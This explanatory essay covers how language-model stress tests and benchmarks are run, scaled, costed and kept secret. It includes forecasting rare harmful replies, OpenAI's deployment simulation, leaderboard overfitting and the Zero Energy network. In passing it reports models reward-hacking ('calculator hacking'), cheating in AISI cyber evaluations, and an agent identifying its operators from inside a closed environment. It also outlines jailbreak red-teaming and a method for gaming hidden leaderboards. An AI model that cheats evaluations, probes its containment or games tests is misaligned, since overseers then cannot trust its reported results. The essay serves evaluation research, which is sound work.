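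The study of 480 episodes had much less statistical power. Its confirmation half had only 40 task groups, and because some counted more than others, they were only as informative as about 20 equally weighted groups. With so few, the study had about a 4% chance of confirming a ten-point weakness. The gain's disappearance is a good reason to distrust small leads, but it doesn't show that planning and checking are useless.

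If testers can report "no claim", they will also sometimes withhold a real finding. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues turned 70% of the correct answers to 40 law questions into wrong ones. The confirmation half showed a clear loss of 5.5 points under the frozen rule, but the procedure still made no claim because the description of the affected questions kept changing. A developer should investigate such a result, even though it is too vague to publish as a known weakness.

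Selection inflates the best scores as well as exaggerating weak spots. Developers often try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score, which is partly luck. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference figure, depending on the subject and the tuning method.

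Much of that difference is not luck. The reference is an average over all the shortlisted prompts, weighted so evenly that a prompt scoring 5 points higher counts only about 5% more. Anyone who deploys the best prompt can expect to beat that average. The paper also includes a fairer comparison, in which the best prompt on half of the questions is scored on the other half, over ten different splits. The winner's original score was 0.7 to 0.9 points above that result. An error of this size can make a useless prompt change look like an improvement.

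### From a thousand prompts to a billion

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a failure that only one prompt in a million causes, but a tester can still measure how close the model came to failing. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has a probability of producing a harmful reply, which may be tiny but not zero. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger deployment.

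The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method therefore fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 should then produce a harmful reply about once in 60 tries.

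Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, rather than the probability of any harmful reply. Their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

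The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt.

It did worse on natural prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

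A rare kind of prompt can cause this error even if the test is a fair sample. In another of their experiments, a model had to protect a password, and optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including no such attack, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, a line fitted to its scores describes only the ordinary prompts. Better curve fitting can't fix this if scores on ordinary prompts don't help predict scores on the rare ones.

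Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. But they warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so testers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

Another difficulty is that estimating a tiny probability for each prompt takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. It adjusts the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, then samples from that version. It counts each harmful reply according to how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version, so a reply that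 the original was a thousand times less likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on closed models.

Testing a model with one reply per request can miss harmful replies that appear with repeated sampling. On 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% when sampled once per request. After 10,000 replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The judge sometimes flags harmless replies as harmful, and these errors add up over so many samples. But they probably don't explain most of the increase, because Olmo 3 7B's rate was only 17.9% with the same judge.

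Angell and colleagues then predicted the worst case for unseen rewordings of the requests and reported a close match. This was easier than the task Jones and colleagues attempted, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both.

A developer can directly estimate the rate of failures that are common enough to appear in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI compares the predicted rates with those it finds after release.

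For stress testing, the most important comparison is between the simulation and OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The challenging prompts may still be good for finding faults, but a higher failure rate on them did not reliably predict that users would see more failures.

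The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many barely changed. Its worst error was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also expected to detect only failures that occur in at least about 0.003% of traffic, so rarer ones still require extrapolation or a deliberate search.

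### Who needs the profile and who needs the total

A developer mainly needs the failure profile, because it shows what to fix. If OpenAI had predicted only a total across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the 21-fold error on calculator hacking could have gone unnoticed. But a long profile can also show false weaknesses. If each of 20 independent results has a 5% chance of looking worse by accident, at least one will do so 64% of the time. A developer can tolerate some of these if the team retests each apparent weakness on new tasks before rebuilding anything. A total is still convenient for choosing among dozens of training runs.

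A company buying a model needs the failure rates for the situations that match its planned use. It can then replace the benchmark designer's weights with its own by multiplying each failure rate by how often the situation will arise and what a failure would cost. If it doesn't know how often a situation will arise, a small pilot will probably help more than another leaderboard.

The buyer also has to decide whether to trust the benchmark. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assessed 26 benchmarks as evidence for decisions about using a model. It scored each one separately for comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity, and found that every benchmark had a significant risk of misleading users on at least one of these. Researchers' and buyers' needs conflict most over longevity. Researchers want public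 questions so that they can study individual errors, while buyers are better off with secret ones, which can't leak into training data. The scores depend on expert judgement, and five reviewers of one benchmark agreed on only 117 of 196 items, so a small difference between two benchmarks' scores means little.

A total score is risky for a regulator because a developer can offset a dangerous weakness with good results elsewhere. Separate limits for each hazard prevent this, but they require much more testing. If a system safely answered all 264 requests in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, its overall failure rate on requests like these would be below 1.1% with 95% confidence. For any single hazard, with only 24 requests, the upper bound would be 12%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 requests per hazard, all answered safely, or 3,289 for all eleven hazards.

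Requiring a perfect record on all 3,289 trials would also be a mistake, because a system that failed only 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the limit, would have about a 4% chance of passing. A workable rule has to allow a few failures per hazard and require more trials to compensate.

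## What stress tests cost to run and renew

Extra trials make any conclusion about a model more reliable, but they cost money. In an ordinary benchmark, the model answers each question once, and a short program often scores the answer. A stress test may also need a second model to attack the one being tested, a third to judge the results, people to check those judgments, a simulated environment and a secure place to run everything.

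| Cost | What makes it grow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Number of items or battles, and attempts at each | 13,189 in the 945 battles run by Jain and colleagues |
| Attacker calls | Number of rounds, and how much history the attacker rereads | Another 13,189 in the same battles |
| Judging | Number of responses, and judges for each | Up to 18,000 verdicts to calibrate 50 new items |
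| Human labels | Number of systems, and how rare real failures are | About 128 hours per system in the calculation below |
| Environment | Realism, and repairs after mistakes | Five months to build the Zero Energy network |
| Security | Harm that an escape or a leak could do | Isolation, monitoring, locked storage for attack prompts |

### Fifteen rounds instead of one

At up to 15 rounds each, the 945 battles could have needed 14,175 calls to the targets, compared with 945 for a one-round test. Jain and colleagues recorded 13,189 rounds, or 93% of the maximum. Stopping at the attacker's first success saved few calls because the attackers lost 837 battles. A lost battle normally runs all 15 rounds, so a safer target takes more calls and costs more to test.

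Each round also needed a call to the attacker, bringing the total to 26,378 calls. The team did not record what the calls cost, but estimates from the saved text that they used about 110 million tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. The team logged 104 hours of battles.

The attacker's cost grows faster than the number of rounds because in each round the attacker rereads its earlier attempts and the replies. If every round adds the same amount of text, the attacker rereads one unit of text in round 2, two in round 3 and so on. That adds up to 10 units over five rounds and 105 over fifteen, so tripling the number of rounds increases the rereading more than tenfold.

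Each failure also cost more to find in later rounds. The first five rounds took about 100 target calls per win, the next five about 120 and the last five about 190. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore find more failures by running many short battles, but finding out what a persistent attacker can achieve requires paying for the late rounds.

Preparation was also expensive. Early screening of 36 candidate scenarios, with ten runs in each of three set-ups, took 1,080 runs, more than the main experiment. Replaying old attacks is much cheaper. The team's 558 replays took about 3,900 target calls and no attacker, so developers can afford to rerun known attacks after every fix.

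### Fifty new items

Extending a difficulty scale is also expensive. When a model falls outside the scale's range, Wang and colleagues' method adds about 50 items and runs each one 40 times on each of nine calibration models. That takes about 18,000 responses (50 × 9 × 40), not counting the search for the items. For three of the four behaviours, a language model also has to judge each response.

The short adaptive test needs only about 2,000 responses from the new model, while running every anchor item would take between 7,320 and 16,640, depending on the behaviour. Extending the test with new items takes more responses than running every anchor item. It is still affordable because the calibration models are open-weight and fairly small, and the new items can be reused to test later models.

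Running fewer trials on more items might be a better use of the same money. Real models do not quite follow the Rasch formula, and repeating an item does not correct the resulting errors. Ten trials on each of 200 items would probably place a model more accurately than 40 trials on each of 50, although it would require finding four times as many items.

### What a simulated attack costs

Prices for agents are easier to find. Help Net Security gives the median cost of solving Zero Energy, the simulated company network of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds the fastest run. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* has prices for runs of 100 million tokens on the institute's earlier networks:

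| Model | Test | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | $168 (median), about $50 (fastest) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | $429 (median) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Earlier networks | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Earlier networks | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Earlier networks | $1.19 |

At these prices, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points would take 96 runs and cost about $16,000. The same precision for GPT-6 Astra would cost about $41,000. Testers who stop at ten or twelve runs save money but get wide margins of error.

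AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable. This is sensible for average scores, but stopping rules need care when failures are rare. After 20 trials without a failure, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. A program that stopped whenever the standard error looked small would therefore stop before running enough trials to detect rare failures.

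Building the environment probably costs far more than running it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Even two people working on it full time at $10,000 a month each would have earned $100,000 over the five months, about 15 times the cost of the 23 successful runs.

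Engadget reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the network. But GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. The success rate no longer separates the two Astra models, though running time and cost still do. The network may also remain useful for other companies' models, which AISI plans to test.

Repairs add to the cost. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation inside the network after a setup error gave the models a head start. To compare the rebuilt version with the old one, AISI will also have to pay to rerun the old models.

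Stress tests need dedicated staff for security and supervision. In a test that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a closed environment worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one of the operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, even though AISI had taken countermeasures. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to examine the logs even when a run appears to have succeeded.

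### Paying people to check the judge

Automated judging is cheap, but people have to measure the judge's errors. Suppose a judge misses about 10% of real failures, and a tester wants to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. The tester needs about 384 real failures. If one response in ten is a failure, people must label about 3,840 random responses to find that many, which takes 128 hours at two minutes each.

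The tester has to repeat this for every system. Labelling a larger share of the responses that the judge flagged than of the others would reduce the work, as long as the tester corrects for the uneven sample.

Selecting good items also takes a lot of work. MLCommons needed about 144,000 responses just to screen candidate prompts for its jailbreak benchmark, because it tested about 12,000 prompts on each of twelve systems.

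### Cheaper scores and rare failures

Developers run the same benchmarks again and again during training, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible combinations had a score. They found that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark account for most of the differences. Leaving out constants, the relation is

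log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) ≈ *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂

where *s* is the score as a fraction, the *a*s describe the model and the *b*s describe the benchmark. A program finds the numbers that best fit the known scores and uses them to fill the gaps.

The method used a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks to predict its other scores, with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five raised it to 4.55. When the method used only older data to predict scores for 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.83 points. Although half of the errors are larger than the median, the predictions are accurate enough for many routine decisions, since changing the harness alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

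Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, shorten individual benchmarks instead. Their method, BestRand, has three steps:

1. Draw a random pool of items and run a few cheap "probe" models on it.
2. Draw many small subsets from the pool.
3. Keep the subset on which the probe models' average scores come closest to their averages on the whole pool.

With 10% of the items, BestRand's average error on 44 text benchmarks was 2.67 points, compared with 3.17 for a plain random subset. On ten agent benchmarks, it was 4.82 points, compared with 5.48. These average improvements are modest, and the main benefit is avoiding the occasional very bad subset.

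Those bad subsets occur because models tend to fail the same items. A subset that happens to be too easy for one model is then too easy for most of them. For *M* models and a random subset of *k* out of *N* items, the standard deviation of this shared error is about

*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*M*) × √((*N* − *k*)/(*k*(*N* − 1)))

where *σ* is the typical spread of a model's item scores and *ρ* is the correlation between models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, a tester keeps 100, the models pass about 80% of them and *ρ* is 0.5. With many models, the shared error has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so about one subset in twenty shifts the average by more than 5.3 points. Adding more models hardly helps. But an error that all models share leaves their order mostly intact, so it does more damage to a test that certifies a level than to one that only ranks models.

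Both shortcuts are designed to estimate average scores and can easily miss rare failures. Suppose 3 of the 1,000 items make a model give dangerous instructions. A random subset of 100 has a 73% chance of containing none of them, yet leaving them out changes the score by only about 0.3 points. BestRand doesn't solve this problem if its probe models handle those three items safely.

Predicting whole benchmarks has the same limitation. Two numbers per model are unlikely to reveal opposite weaknesses like those Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed in the password and paper-judging scenarios, unless the benchmarks that have already been run include something similar. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails.

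A safer shortcut is to keep every item that has caused a serious failure in any earlier model and sample only the rest. If 50 of 1,000 items qualify, keeping them all and a tenth of the others leaves 145 items. Each sampled item then counts ten times in the average. The short version still misses failures on items that no earlier model failed, so a developer could use it during training and run the full test before release.

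### How published scores use up a test

A hidden test can become less reliable even if nobody sees its questions, because every published score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A developer submits 100 sets of random answers, notes the scores and reverses every set that scored below 50%. The developer then answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 sets. On average, these answers score about 60% on the hidden test but would score 50% on new questions. With 500 random sets, the score on the hidden test would reach about 71%.

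Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder in 2015. The leaderboard shows only the best score so far and updates it only when a submission beats it by a clear margin. Random answers almost never do that, so the developer in the example would learn next to nothing.

With the Ladder, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the margin is 5 points, the best score can rise at most 20 times, so relatively few sequences of feedback are possible. The test has to be accurate only for the submissions that those sequences could lead to.

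The Ladder may also explain why some old public benchmarks held up so well, since researchers who pay attention only to convincing improvements are in effect following its rule. A study of more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, found little evidence of serious overfitting from ordinary use of leaderboards.

That explanation becomes weaker when a test reports many results. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied leaderboards with several criteria that users may weight as they like. In one of their examples, three models have these losses, where lower is better:

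| Model | Criterion A | Criterion B |
|---|---|---|
| First submission | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Second submission | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third submission | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the second submission beats the first by 0.4 to 0.5. If only criterion B counts, the third beats both. Each new model sets a record under some weighting, so the leaderboard has to release new information each time. With few criteria, models can set records by a clear margin only a limited number of times, but the limit can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

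For a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed therefore grows with log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is at least a constant times log *k*, the size needed grows with √*k*. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, log *k* doubles but √*k* grows tenfold. These are worst-case results for how large a test must be to stay accurate whatever the developers do.

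Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four real benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their attacker submitted "routers", programs that sent each question at random to one of two language models, and then combined the routers by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard released the scores on every criterion for any router that no earlier submission matched or beat on all of them. In the other, it released only new records in the overall score. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones:

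| Benchmark | False winners, scores by criterion | False winners, overall score only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 100% | 61.2% |

Detailed feedback made the attack more successful on every benchmark, but the attack still worked on three of the four without it. The attacker had 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. Few leaderboards would accept that many from one team, though a developer can run a public test privately as often as it likes. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes this kind of damage.

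### Keeping failure profiles without wearing out the test

Developers and buyers need failure profiles, but a developer can learn more about the hidden test from a profile than from a total score. The resulting damage to the test depends on what testers release rather than how much they measure. If the leaderboard publishes only a single total with fixed weights, then in theory the number of criteria behind it doesn't affect the damage.

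A tester can give developers full profiles on a practice set and use a separate hidden set for official results. Developers could submit a model to the hidden set a few times and see only its total score, and the tester could publish one full profile for each publicly released model. Buyers would still get current information, but developers could not use hundreds of profiles to tune a single model. The tester can publish the remaining details when it retires the hidden set.

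Adaptive attacks slow this wear because the attacker writes new messages in every battle, but they don't prevent it, since the scenarios and success checks usually stay the same. Jain and colleagues have published both, so a developer could train a model to protect the password used there without making it better at keeping other secrets.

### Replacing old items

Dynabench, which Douwe Kiela, Max Bartolo and colleagues presented in 2021, was an early large attempt to keep language tests up to date. People wrote examples to fool the current model, and the successful ones were used in the next round. In *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues say that its central infrastructure and the difficulty of expanding human annotation limited its reach. MLCommons later took over the platform.

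Repeated rounds also have a theoretical limit. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), by Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt, analyses a cycle in which people collect a model's errors and developers train the next model on the old and new data together. In this analysis, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. Each new model fits the combined data only approximately, so it may correct recent errors and bring back older ones. Disagreement between annotators makes the problem worse. Arranging the rounds in a hierarchy guarantees more progress but is much more complex to run.

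This result concerns whether the cycle keeps improving models. A tenth round may still give testers useful new items, even if training on them no longer helps. But people will find it harder to write items that stronger models get wrong, so each item will probably cost more.

LiveBench avoids some of this labour by adding new tasks every month and publishing them after use. According to Wohnig and colleagues, this slows leaks, but the benchmark still depends on one team's willingness to maintain it. Scores from different months also aren't directly comparable.

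Suppose a tester replaces a tenth of the items each month, chosen at random. Neighbouring versions share 90% of their items, so linking their scales is easy, but only 28% of the original items remain after a year. If each monthly link adds an independent error, the total error after twelve links is about 3.5 times that of one link. Keeping a small set of secret anchor items in every version avoids this build-up, but those items are the most likely to leak.

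Fresh items can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The model may have known some of the old vulnerabilities from training, or the new ones may simply be harder. Running several older models on both versions would help separate these explanations, but it would require many more runs.

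### Secret tests and outside scrutiny

Keeping a test secret makes it last longer but makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders found many of the faults described in earlier sections because they could read the questions. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, found harmless requests in a jailbreak test by reading ten of its prompts. If those prompts had been secret, readers would have seen only an alarming jailbreak success rate.

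MLCommons tries to balance openness and secrecy. According to Maple and colleagues, it publishes its scoring rules, the judge's measured error rates, overall results for each system and pooled results for each hazard. It withholds the attack prompts, the code, the names of the specific attacks and the models that make up the judge. Publishing these would help people misuse AI systems and let developers train for the test. Misuse is a particular worry with open-weight models, because nobody can fix every downloaded copy.

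Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions. So far, these examinations have included a member organisation's review of the attack code. A member is less independent of MLCommons than an outside critic would be. The consortium could strengthen the arrangement by letting outside auditors publish the errors they find, provided they don't reveal the prompts.

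MLCommons also withholds each system's results by hazard because it cannot yet give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. Buyers therefore lack the breakdown of failures that would be most useful to them. MLCommons plans to publish these results once it can measure the uncertainty.

Wohnig and colleagues would share control more widely. Their proposal, PeerBench, works roughly like a supervised exam:

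1. Contributors write secret tests and register a digital fingerprint of each one, so that nobody can later change it unnoticed.
2. The platform gives each test once to every registered model.
3. At least three reviewers rate the test, seeing small random parts of it while it is still live.
4. Better tests from contributors with better reputations count for more in a model's score.
5. The platform retires old tests and publishes them with the models' answers and the reviews.

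Contributors and reviewers put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct. The platform spreads the work of writing items across many people and eventually opens everything to inspection. However, reviewers gain reputation when their ratings agree with the consensus, so a reviewer who spots a flaw that everyone else has missed would lose reputation, at least until the platform publishes the test.

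PeerBench also involves a trade-off between speed and fairness. If it tests each model on arrival, models are tested on different items, and a developer may have already seen some of them when an earlier model was tested. If it tests a group of models on the same day, the comparison within that group is fair, but developers have to wait and comparisons between groups are weaker. Wohnig and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, although their prototype favours immediate results.

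Test questions are especially hard to keep secret with closed models, because the tester has to send them to the developer's computers. Contracts can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but outsiders can't easily check whether the developer complies. With an open-weight model, the tester can run everything privately.

### Who can afford what

A university group can afford paired tests, replays and short adaptive searches, especially on open-weight models. Ten runs on one of AISI's earlier networks would cost about $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $850 with Claude Opus 4.6. Because such a group can't pay for secure storage and regular audits, it is usually better off publishing everything and accepting that its test will become less useful over time. It can also share the work with outside teams, as Jain and colleagues did in their open competition.

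A consortium can draw on its members' staff and money for secret prompts, human labels and controlled review. But some members may sell the systems it tests, so outside auditors matter more than in a university project. A large developer can afford almost any test of its own models, including repeated full runs, but its conflict of interest makes the results hard to trust.

Simulated networks with serious security requirements suit government institutes and the largest companies. An institute can spread the cost of building a network by testing many companies' models on it, but only if the network stays difficult long enough. On the Zero Energy network, the success rate reached its ceiling with the first model that AISI reported solving it.

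PeerBench would need steady income to pay for computing and reviewers. Wohnig and colleagues suggest modest fees from model developers, public funding to help academic teams take part, and a neutral host such as NIST or MLCommons. They compare the oversight they want to that of credit-rating agencies such as Moody's. But bond issuers pay for their own ratings, which gives the agencies a reason to please them, and developer fees could put similar pressure on PeerBench. Public money, or a fee that every developer pays whatever its score, would make that pressure easier to resist.
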